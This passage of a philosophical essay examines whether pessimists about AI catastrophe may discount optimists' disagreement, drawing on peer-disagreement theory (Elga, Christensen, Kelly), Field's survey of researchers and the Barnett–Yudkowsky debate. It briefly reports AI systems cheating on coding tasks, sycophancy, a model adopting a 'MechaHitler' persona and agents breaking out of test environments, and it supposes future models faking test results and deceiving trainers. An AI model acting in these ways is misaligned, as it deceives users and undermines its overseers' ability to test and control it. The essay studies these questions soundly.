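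This matters for catastrophe risk because a sudden jump would leave developers less time to discover that their safety methods had stopped working. Pope's evidence counts against a large hidden advantage only in the systems people had tried, and a pessimist could reply that those early systems were too weak to show what continuous learning would do for a much more capable model.

Pope misread one argument, but he accepted the correction in public and answered the argument Yudkowsky had actually made, so the exchange doesn't show that he had failed to engage. It shows that a long, detailed rebuttal may partly answer a claim nobody made. Pope's readers couldn't easily have noticed this if Yudkowsky hadn't replied.

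More recent critics have also challenged the claim that methods which work on weak systems will fail on strong ones. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* argues that developers only have to handle the difference between each model and the next, so methods for GPT-3 don't need to work on its distant successors. One reader answered that danger may not grow in step with ability. Several models in a row might seem harmless, and then the next ordinary improvement might produce one that can fake its test results and interfere with the training of later models. So steady progress in AI does not by itself show that the danger will rise steadily enough for developers to respond.

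### How many AI researchers know the arguments

Pope and Christiano both specialise in alignment. Field surveyed other AI researchers to find out what they know about it, emailing 1,090 people and receiving 111 responses (about 10%). Most recipients had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. He also contacted about 100 PhD students, roughly 20 LinkedIn connections, and safety researchers from a fellowship programme in Cambridge.

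About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. That 9% would be about ten people if the percentages covered everyone. Fewer may have answered the questions about beliefs, because all nine average scores for the safety researchers are multiples of one seventh, as expected if seven of them answered.

Field asked how well people knew four AI safety concepts. "Scalable oversight" means supervising systems that are becoming more capable than people. "Coherent extrapolated volition" is the idea that AI should pursue what a wiser and better-informed humanity would want.

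| Concept | Never heard of it, or only heard the term | Know it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 8% |

According to the abstract, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but this conflicts with the paper's own table. The 21% are those who said they knew the concept well or fairly well. In the table, 63% had at most heard the term, so the other 37% must have heard of it and known at least a little about it. The total who had heard of it could be much higher than 37%, because the 63% includes people who recognised the term but knew nothing more.

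Some of this ignorance comes from ordinary specialisation. In the same survey, 43% of respondents had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, a basic idea in the theory of machine learning. Still, instrumental convergence is central to the pessimists' case, and someone who has never come across the idea under any name can't have answered it.

People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are "generally overstated". The correlation was −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for only about 5% of the variation in answers. With 111 respondents, a standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to −0.40. Field calls the relationship between unfamiliarity and lower concern strong, which seems to overstate it. He suggests more cautiously that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research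 rather than from disagreeing with it.

### Why the correlation does not show what causes concern

People may learn the concepts because they are already worried. Suppose 1,000 researchers hear a short version of the arguments and 100 find it convincing. Fifty of those 100 go on to study the subject, as do 18 of the other 900. Of the 68 people who now know the concepts, 50 (74%) are worried, compared with about 5% of the remaining 932. Familiarity would then correlate strongly with concern, even though studying had changed nobody's mind.

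The safety researchers alone could also account for much of the correlation. On a five-point scale, their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57, and everyone else's was about 3.3. If they also scored two points higher on familiarity, which seems plausible, the difference between the two groups would produce a correlation of roughly −0.17, even if familiarity were unrelated to concern within each group. Many of them probably chose to work on safety because they were concerned. A survey that excluded them might find little connection between familiarity and concern.

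We don't know what the 90% of people who didn't reply to Field would have said. Those interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply, or sceptics may have welcomed the chance to object.

One part of the survey tested whether learning about the arguments changes people's minds. Field randomly gave each participant one of four short readings. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, a news article about preventing the misuse of AI, did not mention existential risk. Participants rated the same nine statements before and after reading. Their concern rose slightly, but Field found no significant effect.

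Because the readings were assigned at random, this is better evidence about causes than the correlation is. But the readings took under five minutes, and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, or about 22 for each reading. An experiment this small could miss a moderate effect, and such short readings provide little evidence about the effect of spending months on the arguments. The survey as a whole gives Nadia good reason to think that many AI researchers have not studied the pessimists' case, but very little reason to think they would become pessimists if they did.

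### Why outsiders rarely learn the vocabulary

Most respondents didn't know the term "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to the idea behind the term. Some people who didn't know the term must therefore have reached or picked up the conclusion anyway, so a test of vocabulary can make people seem less familiar with an argument than they are.

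According to Pope's summary of Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, small groups with counterintuitive beliefs develop an internal language that sceptical outsiders usually don't bother to learn. The outsiders then give general reasons for thinking the belief implausible, without addressing the group's specific arguments.

The outsiders may be behaving reasonably. Many small groups hold surprising beliefs, and nobody has time to master the literature of each one. If most of these beliefs turn out to be false, a busy researcher may do better to rely on general considerations, such as how often people have wrongly predicted the end of the world. But to insiders, who keep hearing the same broad objections, their critics will seem to be avoiding the real issue.

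Hanson's explanation would apply whether or not the group was right, so the fact that outsiders haven't learned the vocabulary is no evidence that the pessimists' arguments are sound. But it does mean that Nadia can learn less about those arguments from the outsiders' dissent. If Owen rejects the arguments only because he distrusts predictions of doom in general, he would have rejected excellent arguments just as quickly. His general reason may still be good, and she should take it into account, but she already knows how often such predictions have failed, so she learns little from the fact that Owen finds this persuasive too.

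### Who decides which problems are hardest

Pessimists can't point to an agreed list of problems that every optimist should have addressed. Barnett and colleagues complain that critics have "no standard argument to respond to" and no single text that unites the AI safety community, although they think Yudkowsky and Soares's book comes closest.

An optimist may have engaged with the arguments a pessimist considers strongest without the pessimist noticing. When Pope published his objections to the interview, Yudkowsky asked why he had chosen off-the-cuff remarks to a general audience, and suggested that he pick an item from the 2022 list. Pope had already published a reply to the list's item on evolution seven months earlier. By his count, that reply had received less than 5% as many comments as his new post received in a day.

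Some problems are also hard only if AI develops as Yudkowsky expects. His list says that the first developers to build a very powerful system must use it for a "pivotal act", one drastic step that stops everyone else from building a dangerous system. His illustration is destroying all the world's graphics processors, though he does not recommend it. A researcher who expects many developers to advance gradually, with plenty of early warnings, thinks the problem of aligning a system for such an act will never arise, so he has little reason to work on it. If Nadia downgrades him for avoiding the hardest problem, she is relying on her own view of how AI will develop, which may be circular.

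Both sides treat as fundamental at least the question of whether a system trained to behave well when people can supervise it will still do so when they can't. Pope asks this directly, and several items on Yudkowsky's list raise it. It seems fair to expect anyone who gives a confident estimate of catastrophe risk, high or low, to have thought hard about this question. Pope easily meets that requirement, which is much weaker than having worked on every problem Yudkowsky lists.

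Yudkowsky has set a far more demanding standard. He wrote that reading his list could not make anyone a core alignment researcher. That would take the ability to write it "from scratch without anybody else prompting you", which he said is what makes somebody "a peer of its author". Nobody who learned the arguments from him could pass this test, however good their answers. This applies to pessimists as well as optimists, so the test gives most pessimists no advantage over Pope.

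On a more reasonable version, facing a problem means trying to solve it, not just reading about it. One defender of the book says that Yudkowsky and Soares are pessimistic because they spent many years looking for solutions and found none, and that a non-expert who became equally pessimistic from the book alone would be making a mistake. This explains how they could be more confident than their published arguments seem to justify. But other people can take account of their failure without repeating it. Suppose a small institute would certainly fail to solve alignment if catastrophe were coming, and would have an 80% chance of failing even if the field as a whole later succeeded and no catastrophe came. Its failure should then raise Owen's estimate from 5% to only about 6%. These figures are invented, but we would usually expect a small team to fail at a difficult problem, even one that has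 a solution.

### Whether engagement makes people more accurate

People who engage with an argument are less likely to overlook it, but they can still misjudge how strong it is. Yudkowsky, Christiano and Pope have all studied the main arguments closely, and their estimates of the risk range from near-certainty to about 5%. Unless they are answering different versions of the question, at least one of them must be badly wrong.

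Alignment research rarely settles disagreements. Yudkowsky compares it to computer security, where people prove their expertise by breaking other people's systems. Pope points out that security researchers can usually tell whether an attack has worked, but in alignment, people often disagree about what a result means. He describes a dispute about whether training could produce self-reinforcing patterns that exploit flaws in the training process and take it over. One researcher built an artificial case where this happened. About two and a half years later, another increased the setup from 16 dimensions to 1,000 and got very different results, which weakly suggested that such patterns become less common as systems grow. Real networks have far more dimensions, and people drew different conclusions. Someone who had followed the whole dispute would know more than someone who hadn't, but could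 still be wrong about large networks.

Experience of failure can mislead people too. Yudkowsky's Dartmouth example shows newcomers who were far too hopeful, but Pope gives an example of veterans who were too gloomy. Specialists in learning theory expected very large networks to memorise their training data and fail on anything new, and their detailed explanations of why deep learning should not work turned out to be wrong. Both examples are about making machines more capable rather than making them safe. Together they suggest that a field's veterans know many reasons why things are hard, some of which may not apply to the next method.

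Yudkowsky has misjudged the difficulty of research at least once. In a debate with Christiano, he assumed that generative adversarial networks, a method for training AI to make images, had not worked on the first try. Pope reports that Ian Goodfellow, who invented them, had them working in less than a day. Pope chose this example to support his case, and one mistake is weak evidence about Yudkowsky's judgment in general. But the mistake was about how readily a new idea in machine learning will work, and Yudkowsky was using the example to argue that Christiano's plan for alignment was too complicated to succeed quickly.

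Forecasts are a better test than anecdotes. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* says that several of Yudkowsky's critics predicted the course of AI more accurately than he did. One commenter objected that this was true mainly of Christiano, whose lead over Yudkowsky was modest and who seemed to have lost a bet about AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Another said that several people, including themselves, had shared Christiano's predictions at the time. The first commenter accepted that Christiano was not alone but maintained that nobody had predicted events very precisely.

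The commenter who had agreed with Christiano also reported spending a substantial amount of time on MIRI's writing. They took MIRI to be predicting that an AI would improve itself to great power within days or months, before anyone built anything comparable. Around 2018 or 2019, they had found this completely implausible, and they said they would have made worse forecasts if they had deferred to MIRI. Another reader disputed this interpretation of MIRI, citing a 2008 essay in which Yudkowsky left open how fast AI would improve. If that reader is right, a careful critic still misunderstood the pessimists' prediction after years of engagement. Otherwise, that engagement led the critic to reject a prediction that has so far not come true.

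## Whether disagreeing can itself be grounds for a lower rating

Suppose Owen has read the core arguments, can state them accurately and has answered Nadia's rejoinders, yet still puts the risk at 5%. Nadia can no longer complain about what he has read, and she has found no fault in his skills or motives. She might still count the disagreement itself against him, because she thinks anyone who really understood the arguments would accept them.

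### "Anyone who understood the argument would accept it"

Nadia could mean this as a prediction. To test it, she would need a measure of understanding that doesn't depend on agreement, such as asking several people who accept the arguments whether Owen's summary is accurate. She could then see whether people who summarize the arguments accurately come to accept them. For some arguments they would. Nearly everyone who follows Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers accepts it, so if Owen rejected the proof, Nadia could reasonably infer from other people's reactions, without relying on her own opinion of the proof, that he had misunderstood a step.

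The pessimists' arguments have no record of reliably convincing people who understand them. The sceptics in the 2023 forecasting study could summarise the arguments well, and Christiano has debated them at length, yet all of them remained far from certain of catastrophe.

If Nadia replies that Christiano and the sceptics can't have fully understood, she is treating acceptance as part of what understanding means, and no example could prove her wrong. She would also learn nothing new about Owen, since "he doesn't understand" would only mean that he disagrees.

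Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, considers the same move in a dispute about the equal weight view, which Kelly and Wedgwood reject. A defender might say that the arguments for the view are plainly good, so Kelly and Wedgwood must have a blind spot about disagreement, however talented they are in general. Weatherson grants that experts can have blind spots, and he rejects the equal weight view himself, but he points out that its defenders can't use this argument. The view is meant for cases where someone rejects reasoning that we find compelling. If rejecting that reasoning were enough to stop someone from being our peer, the view would never apply.

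### The horse race

Elga argues that people can't learn who is the better judge from disagreement alone. Suppose two friends who consider themselves equally good at judging horse races watch a race between Horse A and Horse B. One becomes confident that A won, and the other equally confident that B did. If the first friend could reasonably be 70% confident that she was right, the disagreement alone would give her some evidence that she was the better judge, because she had probably called this race correctly and her friend wrongly.

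If they went on to disagree about many races, her evidence would seem to grow. With a 70% chance of being right each time, she would be about 95% confident after 20 disagreements that she had been right more often than her friend. After 100, she would be almost certain. But she would only have compared her verdicts with his, without learning who won any of the races. Elga calls gaining confidence this way bootstrapping and considers it absurd. It would be absurd even if she had judged most of the races correctly, because comparing verdicts could not show her that.

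He compares it to someone who tests her colour vision by looking at a wall, seeing red, and concluding that her eyes worked because the wall is red. Even if she repeated this with a hundred walls, she would still be relying on her eyesight to check her eyesight.

Nadia and Owen could check their twenty predictions about trained models against how the models later behaved. If they disagreed about twenty questions on superintelligence instead, she would have no results to check, and counting his answers as twenty mistakes would be bootstrapping. It would also be bootstrapping to conclude that optimists reason badly about AI solely because one after another rejects the core arguments.

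A pessimist might object that some opinions are too absurd to treat this way. Elga discusses an example in which two friends split the bill for a modest dinner, and one calculates that each owes $28 while the other calculates $280. The first friend may trust her own answer because, before doing the sum, she would have expected that if a friend's answer struck her as insane, the friend would probably be wrong. But if he finds her answer just as insane, and each of them has been wrong in about half of their past disputes of this kind, she should think his answer as likely to be right as hers.

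An optimist may find 95% as absurd as Nadia finds 5%. They can't use past disputes to judge whose sense of absurdity is more reliable, because nobody has ever settled a dispute about human extinction.

### What Independence forbids

The principle behind these verdicts is Independence. Christensen's version, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, requires people deciding whether to change their minds to judge a dissenter's credentials without relying on the reasoning behind their own view. He wants to rule out dismissals such as "She disagrees with me, but I'm right, so she's wrong, and I needn't worry about her opinion." If people could argue like this, an amateur could dismiss any number of experts.

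Christensen also has a more general reason. He imagines taking part in a trial of a drug that ruins people's algebra without their noticing. In earlier sessions he felt clear-headed, but the recordings show him heatedly defending obvious mistakes. Today there is a 50% chance that he has taken the drug, and he has just solved a problem. He should clearly be less confident than usual in his answer, even if his algebra is flawless. But the drug has no bearing on whether a given piece of algebra is valid, so if he relied fully on his reasoning, the chance that he had taken it would not change his confidence. To take that chance seriously, he has to set his reasoning at least partly aside.

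He argues that every sensible view needs something like this, including moderate steadfast views on which a friend's dissent should sometimes make us less confident. For Nadia, a capable researcher's dissent is the same kind of warning as the pill. She can't answer it by rechecking her argument, because she would find the argument convincing even if she had made a mistake.

Independence still lets people use facts about how they reasoned. Suppose Christensen works out his share of a bill on paper, repeats the sum on a calculator, checks it in several ways and gets $43 every time. His friend, who seems to have been just as careful, announces $45. Christensen thinks he may stay confident. Two people this careful almost never get different answers, so something strange must have happened. One of them might be joking, and he can rule that out for himself more easily than for her. He could have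 reasoned this way before seeing the bill, so he isn't relying on the answer being $43.

Nadia can't use this defence. Careful people often disagree about AI risk, so she doesn't need a strange explanation for Owen's estimate and can't infer from his dissent that he is probably joking.

It is harder to say how much reasoning a person must set aside. If Christensen calculates each friend's share as $42.87 before rounding up, he can't dismiss his friend's answer of $45 by citing that figure, because it is a step in the disputed calculation. But if she accepts $42.87 and still insists on $45, he may cite it as a reason to reject her answer. He suggests, as a rough first attempt, that we need only set aside the disputed parts of our reasoning.

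On this version, Nadia could fairly rate Owen lower if he contradicted himself. For example, he might agree that human raters make systematic errors but then make an argument that depends on them never rewarding a bad action. She can point out the contradiction without assuming anything he denies.

### Whether many disagreements add up

The bootstrapping argument seems to rule out too much, because people do reasonably lose trust in someone who disagrees with them about everything. Kelly used a case like this against Elga. In Christensen's version, he and a student he doesn't know disagree about one claim after another in a meteorology seminar. After two dozen disagreements, it seems reasonable for him to conclude that the student is a poor judge of meteorology, rather than to lose confidence in two dozen separate beliefs.

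Christensen argues that Independence allows disagreement itself to be grounds for a lower rating, and uses almanacs to show why. Suppose 99% of almanacs are right 98% of the time, and the other 1% come from a careless publisher and are right only 1% of the time. Nadia has excellent reason to believe hers is one of the good ones. She compares it with a stranger's, and the two disagree about every fact she looks up. If the entries are yes-or-no facts and the almanacs' errors are independent, we can calculate what she should think.

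| Disagreements so far | Chance that the stranger's almanac is a bad one | Chance that Nadia's was right about the first fact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 60% |
| 2 | 86% | 93% |
| 3 | 99% | 99.7% |

Someone comparing her almanac with another should trust her almanac's answer much less after one disagreement, but two more in a row should restore that trust. She doesn't need to assume that any particular entry is correct. Two good almanacs would hardly ever disagree three times in a row, so one is almost certainly bad, and she already had reason to think it wasn't hers.

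In the AI debate, Nadia may lack that prior reason. If she trusted her own almanac no more than the stranger's, she could tell from a long run of disagreements that one of them was bad, but not which. To use this argument against Owen, she would need grounds for trusting her judgment about AI that don't come from her reasoning about catastrophe. Confidence alone wouldn't be enough, though a good forecasting record might be.

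The disagreements must also be largely independent. Someone who thinks training data shapes a system's goals will probably give the optimistic answer to several questions, including whether good behaviour will last as the system grows stronger. Ten disagreements with that person might therefore count as only one or two.

### Ann and Beth

Elga nevertheless allows people to downgrade some dissenters because of their opinions. His example is Ann and Beth, friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about whether abortion is morally permissible. He argues that Ann need not count Beth as a peer:

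1. They have also discussed allied issues, such as whether human beings have souls and whether it is permissible to withhold treatment from certain terminally ill infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of them.
2. Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, as Independence requires. This doesn't remove her reasoning about the allied issues.
3. She thinks that someone who is wrong about those issues is likely to be wrong about abortion too.
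4. So she expects that if they disagree about abortion, Beth will probably be the one who is mistaken.

So Ann has a reason to doubt Beth's judgment before considering their dispute about abortion, whereas the friends at the racecourse had no such reason to doubt each other.

An obvious objection is that Ann isn't entitled to assume she is right about the allied issues, because Beth disputes those too. On this view, Ann should treat the whole cluster of questions as one large dispute and set aside all her reasoning about it. She could then no longer use Beth's answers as a reason to rate her lower, and might have to suspend judgment about everything in the cluster.

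Elga replies that once Ann has set aside so much, she no longer has a determinate opinion of Beth's reliability. In his analogy, someone who knows the singer Jennifer Lopez from meetings and tabloid reports can say what they think of her apart from the tabloids, but not apart from their belief that the Earth exists, because too much else depends on that belief. For Ann, setting aside the cluster is more like setting aside the Earth's existence. She may still think Beth is good at mathematics, but whether she thinks that makes someone a good judge of ethics depends partly on her moral outlook. So the equal weight view doesn't determine how Ann should respond to the larger dispute, and doesn't require her to suspend judgment.

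He limits this reply to very deep disagreements. If Ann and Beth shared most of their political outlook and disagreed only about abortion and a few closely linked issues, Ann might well count Beth as a peer, or almost one. She would then have to give Beth's opinion significant weight.

Christensen doubts that Ann would be left without any opinion of Beth, even in the extreme case, because Ann still knows that Beth is intelligent, honest and familiar with certain arguments. He also thinks the pressure to compromise should weaken gradually as a disagreement widens, which is hard to explain if Ann stops having an opinion of Beth at some point. On his account, it weakens because Ann has less and less independent evidence that Beth is reliable.

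Another worry is that the exception encourages people to listen only to their own side. Elga accepts that in practice people will defer most to those who share their views on closely related issues. But he says they should hear opposing arguments with an open mind, and that few people agree with their own side about everything. His view would still require much more deference than most people show.

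Beth can use the same exception to downgrade Ann, since she thinks Ann is wrong about souls and rights. The exception may explain why neither has to give way, but an onlooker couldn't use it to tell which of them is the better judge. Elga also applies the rule to a person's earlier self. If the core arguments had transformed Nadia's thinking about AI five years ago, she should now heavily discount her earlier optimism, though her former self would have discounted her present opinion just as heavily.

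### Three optimists

Suppose Nadia has to rate three optimists who all put the risk at 5%. Clara has never read the core arguments, while Owen has read them and answered them in detail. Felix rejects the whole framework. He doubts that "superintelligence" is a coherent idea, that trained networks have goals in any important sense, and that long arguments about systems nobody has built are evidence of anything.

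Nadia can downgrade Clara on grounds independent of the dispute. She can ask Clara what she has read, and the answer will be the same whether or not catastrophe is likely. Nadia also needs some reason besides her own admiration to think the unread arguments matter. She can point out that Pope, who rejects them, thought they deserved a long reply. Clara's not having read them makes her opinion weaker evidence of safety, but not evidence of danger.

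Downgrading Owen for misjudging the evidence on whether training gives systems the intended goals would be circular, because that is what he and Nadia disagree about. Elga's exception would let her downgrade him for being wrong on an allied issue, such as his rejection of the analogy with evolution, but it doesn't apply if the analogy is one of her reasons for expecting training to fail. The analogy is then a step in her disputed reasoning, like the $42.87 in Christensen's example, rather than a separate issue.

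Owen also shares much of Nadia's outlook. Like Pope, he expects present methods to keep working, but suppose he agrees with her that a very capable system with the wrong goals could kill everyone. They then disagree only about training and a few closely linked questions, as in the milder version of Ann and Beth's dispute, where each may have to count the other as a peer. Nadia could still rate Owen lower on independent grounds, such as a poor record of predicting how training changes models. Without such grounds, his disagreement should move her a long way from 95%.

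Her rating of Felix is indeterminate, because to assess him fairly she would have to set aside most of what she believes about AI. She knows that he is honest and has trained large networks for years, but they disagree about whether that experience makes someone a good judge of superintelligence. On Elga's account, she is in Ann's position and has no determinate rating to apply. On Christensen's, she has some independent evidence that Felix is a good judge, but not much, so his dissent should move her a little.

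An indeterminate rating isn't a low one. Nadia has no independent basis for telling an audience that Felix is less reliable than she is. She can only say that she doesn't know how much weight his opinion deserves, and Felix can say the same about hers.

The more two people disagree about, the less either has to defer to the other. Awkwardly, this means a pessimist could escape the pressure to compromise by treating every optimist as a Felix. Few prominent optimists fit that description. LeCun discusses how developers can make AI systems safe, which assumes much common ground. Even the sceptics in the 2023 study expected AI to outperform humans at most economic work by 2100. Narayanan and Kapoor are closer to Felix in one respect, since they deny that anyone has a sound method for estimating the risk, but their objection applies equally to estimates of 5% and 95%.

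### The case against Independence

If Independence is false, Nadia may be able to downgrade Owen for disagreeing. Kelly, in his *Online Papers*, says that we have good reason to reject it. The problem is clearest when someone is plainly unreasonable. A clever, diligent man might read the major studies on smoking and still insist that it doesn't cause lung cancer. The best evidence that he is unreasonable seems to be the studies, which overwhelmingly support the conclusion he denies. But those studies are also Nadia's reason for believing that smoking causes cancer, so Independence requires her to set them aside when she rates him, which seems perverse because this is where her evidence is strongest.

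Christensen considers an even more extreme dissenter, a man in a foil hat who says that nearly everyone is deluded and that he learned this from Elvis, whose image appeared in his waffle. He disputes so many of our beliefs that we have almost nothing left to assess him with. Independence covers only how we rate people, so we need a further rule for how to respond to the rating. Christensen prefers a rule on which we must move towards a dissenter's view only insofar as we have good independent reason to think the dissenter is as well informed and as likely to have reasoned correctly as we are. We have no such reason to think this of the man in the foil hat, so we can largely ignore him. If we instead had to move unless we had independent reason to think ourselves the better judge, he could undermine nearly everything we believe.

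That doesn't fully answer the smoking example, because the man there seems well informed and intelligent. But Nadia could still downgrade him without relying on her own reading of the studies, because nearly all the medical researchers who have studied the question disagree with him. She can't downgrade Owen this way, since near-certainty of catastrophe is a minority position among AI researchers. Even if Kelly is right that overwhelming evidence can justify downgrading someone, Nadia would have to show that the case for catastrophe is overwhelming, which engaged optimists dispute.

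Other philosophers have tried to repair the principle. *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) presents new counterexamples to Christensen's formulation and defends a revised one. *More hope for conciliationism* defends the view that peer disagreement should make us much less confident, but reports that this view has had a largely negative reception. So a pessimist who rejects Independence has serious philosophers on his side, though it doesn't follow that he may ignore the optimists.

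Weatherson argues that the equal weight view undermines itself. Able philosophers disagree about it, so it implies that its defenders should be only about 50% confident in it. They could then apply it only half-heartedly. But its opponents would dispute that response too, so the defenders would have to compromise again, lowering their confidence to 25%, and so on towards zero. Simpson reports Elga's later reply that any principle about what to believe has to be dogmatic about its own correctness, or its advice will be incoherent.

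Weatherson asks why, if we may refuse to compromise about the equal weight view, we can't do the same on other questions. Nadia could ask this about AI. One answer is that Elga makes his exception only to keep a principle from contradicting itself, and Nadia can lower her estimate of catastrophe risk without contradiction. Weatherson now thinks his argument counts against one motivation for the equal weight view rather than against the view itself.

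Yudkowsky objects more broadly to what he calls "modest epistemology", roughly the view that people should distrust their own reasoning when others who seem equally or better qualified disagree. His position is attractive because one person sometimes notices a mistake that a whole field has missed, and if she always deferred to the majority, she could never act on what she had found. Many cranks also believe they have noticed such a mistake, but that doesn't show that she is wrong.

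Independence doesn't always require a dissenter to defer to the majority. She may rely on her track record, on steps in her argument that her critics accept, and on evidence that they have never examined the question. She can also pursue an idea without being nearly certain of it. A researcher who thinks there is a 30% chance that everyone else has missed a fatal flaw in alignment methods has an excellent reason to spend her career on it. Rejecting modesty might justify Yudkowsky in working on a neglected danger, but he needs more to justify near-certainty. His early predictions about AI and nanotechnology are independent evidence that his reasoning can mislead him.

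He could also use modesty to explain why optimists disagree with him. If Clara's estimate is low only because most of her colleagues' estimates are, it adds little to theirs, and Nadia can check this without deciding who is right about AI. But this wouldn't explain Pope's dissent, because he gives his own reasons for it.

### Where different starting points come from

Nadia might say that she and Owen have different priors, the probabilities people start with before they consider the evidence. If both reasoned correctly from the same evidence, perhaps neither has made a mistake and she may keep her estimate. But the economist Robin Hanson argues in "Uncommon priors require origin disputes" that people with different priors must also disagree about how they came to have them. Elga notes that his own view resembles a condition Hanson defends in that paper.

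Suppose that when Nadia was twenty, a coin toss decided whether she spent a year at MIRI or at an AI company. She believes that MIRI left her with a 95% prior on AI catastrophe and that the company would have left her with a 5% prior. Before the toss, she would have had no reason to trust one of these future selves over the other, and learning how the coin landed gave her no evidence about AI. If she now insists on 95%, she is letting the coin toss determine her answer.

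To prefer her prior to Owen's, she needs a reason to think that the way she acquired it makes it more likely to be accurate. She might have learned it from people whose earlier forecasts had come true, which Owen could check. But if she says that MIRI taught her the right view, she is relying on the disputed reasoning again. Owen needs an equally good reason to trust the source of his own prior, since he may have absorbed it from colleagues who had never thought about catastrophe.

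This demand also has a limit, because people can trace a particular belief to a teacher or a book but can't check where their whole outlook came from without relying on that outlook. Hanson's test therefore works best on specific assumptions. The sceptics in the 2023 study started from the slow pace of most change, and the concerned group started from the extinctions that followed the arrival of humans. Both starting points have a basis in real history, and the groups can argue about which is the better guide to AI. Until one group has a better reason for preferring its starting point than that it is their own, neither can use its prior as a reason to rate the other lower.

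## Whether optimists can discount pessimists in the same way

Optimists can turn the pessimists' charge around by putting experiments where the pessimists put theory:

1. Nobody can judge the risk of catastrophe well without having faced the evidence from real machine learning systems.
2. Pessimists have not faced it.
3. So where optimists and pessimists disagree, the pessimists are more likely to be wrong.

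The conclusion again depends on the unstated assumptions that optimists have faced this evidence themselves and that facing it makes people better at estimating catastrophe risk, not just at training models. If "faced" means having read the experiments and worked with the models, Owen can check whether Nadia has done so. But if he means that anyone who took the evidence seriously would have become less worried, he is treating her disagreement as proof that she hasn't faced it.

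If facing the evidence means knowing it, the second premise is false of many pessimists. Nadia has spent five years predicting how trained models behave, and when she and Owen disagreed, she was usually right. Safety researchers as a group knew only slightly less machine learning than the other people in Field's survey. The premise is more plausible when applied to Yudkowsky, whose work is mostly theoretical, and optimists usually apply it to him and Soares.

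### The complaint about missing evidence

Barnett and colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize, published the main version of this charge in November 2025. They ask Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory that has passed some test on existing systems, not for an actual unfriendly superintelligence. Barnett and colleagues found that Yudkowsky and Soares's chapter on why training would fail contains about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens, over 1,400 words about an imaginary AI company, and almost no research.

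The book's online supplement offers examples from real models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks, Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update. Yudkowsky and Soares think we should expect such behaviour if training gives AI systems alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that these are recognisably human faults, so they fit better with the theory that AI systems have human drives. They add that most chatbots rarely behave like this.

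S.K., who posted a copy of the essay on the forum LessWrong with replies between its paragraphs, objects that almost no ordinary person would respond to a badly worded instruction by playing MechaHitler. S.K. also makes a stronger point, that human drives would not make AI safe, since people with such drives have supported genocide. This second point is correct, because a system's motives can be both human and dangerous. But in making it, S.K. gives up part of the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares, who predict that AI's motives will be alien. An optimist could therefore be right about the book and still have to answer an argument that AI is dangerous.

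Barnett and colleagues also repeat Pope's distinction between evolution, which changed only genes, and training, which changes a network's weights directly. They conclude that developers largely get what they train for, just as parents largely succeed in teaching their children to condemn lending money at interest in a culture where everyone condemns it. S.K. points out that such teaching often fails, for instance with extramarital sex. A reader of the essay added that developers adjust the weights only through a simple rule, which would easily fit into DNA, and choose what to reward mostly by trial and error. These replies show that being able to change every weight doesn't by itself give developers control over what a system learns, though they don't show that the analogy with evolution holds.

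### Whether anything could count against the pessimists

Yudkowsky and Soares say a friendly chatbot is weak evidence of friendly motives, because its developers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues think this reasoning makes Yudkowsky and Soares's theory unfalsifiable. They say someone could use the same reasoning to suspect that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies is trying to poison the office.

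Yudkowsky answers this kind of objection in *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology* with a parable about a pyramid scheme. The scheme's spokesman points out that everyone who invested with Bernie Bankman got back 144% of their money after two years. He says that only someone who believed elaborate theories about Bankman's motives could expect the returns to change. But the spokesman is relying on a theory too, that the future will resemble the past. A fraud would also make early payments, so they are weak evidence that the scheme is sound.

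Both analogies depend on experience that we don't have with AI. People trust a coworker's cookies because they have eaten plenty of others safely, and they distrust investments with high, steady returns because many of these have collapsed. Nobody has seen how AI systems that behaved well when they were weak behave once they are superintelligent. So we can't use either comparison to decide how suspicious to be of a friendly model.

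Barnett is more cautious in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*. He grants that GPT-4's ethical behaviour could conceivably be fake, and that the ease of aligning it does not immediately imply that smarter-than-human AI will be easy to align, but he still considers it significant evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on how well a weak system with the wrong goals would behave. S.K. expects such a system to behave well, because no existing model could survive without people or gain anything by destroying them.

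Nadia can accept that and treat good behaviour as very weak evidence against her view, but she can't give it no weight if she counts bad behaviour as evidence for her view. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that the next model will behave badly in a new test, and that this would raise her estimate from 95% to 97%. Then good behaviour must lower it to 94.5%, because her present estimate has to equal the average of the two possible later estimates, weighted by their probabilities. Ten independent good results of that strength would lower her estimate to about 87%. Her theory is therefore falsifiable, though a single reassuring test should hardly change her estimate.

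By the same rule, if good behaviour reassures Owen, the agents that broke out of their test environments in 2026 should worry him at least a little. Barnett and colleagues, writing before companies disclosed those incidents, said the most plausible future risks were those with direct precedents in existing systems. By their own standard, AI systems acting outside their developers' control now look like a more plausible risk.

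### Arguments about systems that do not exist yet

One reader replied to Barnett and colleagues that many arguments about AI risk have to be logical rather than empirical, because some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. If a person can already think of a way for a model to deceive its trainers, a more capable model might find it too.

This is a good answer to anyone who infers that AI is safe because it has not yet caused a catastrophe. An engineer can calculate that a bridge would collapse under a load it has never carried. But engineers trust such calculations because the same theory correctly predicted how other structures behaved under smaller loads, and Barnett and colleagues are asking for that kind of evidence. Without it, a structural argument can show that deception is possible and worth guarding against, but it gives little reason to put the chance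 of catastrophe at 95% rather than 20%.

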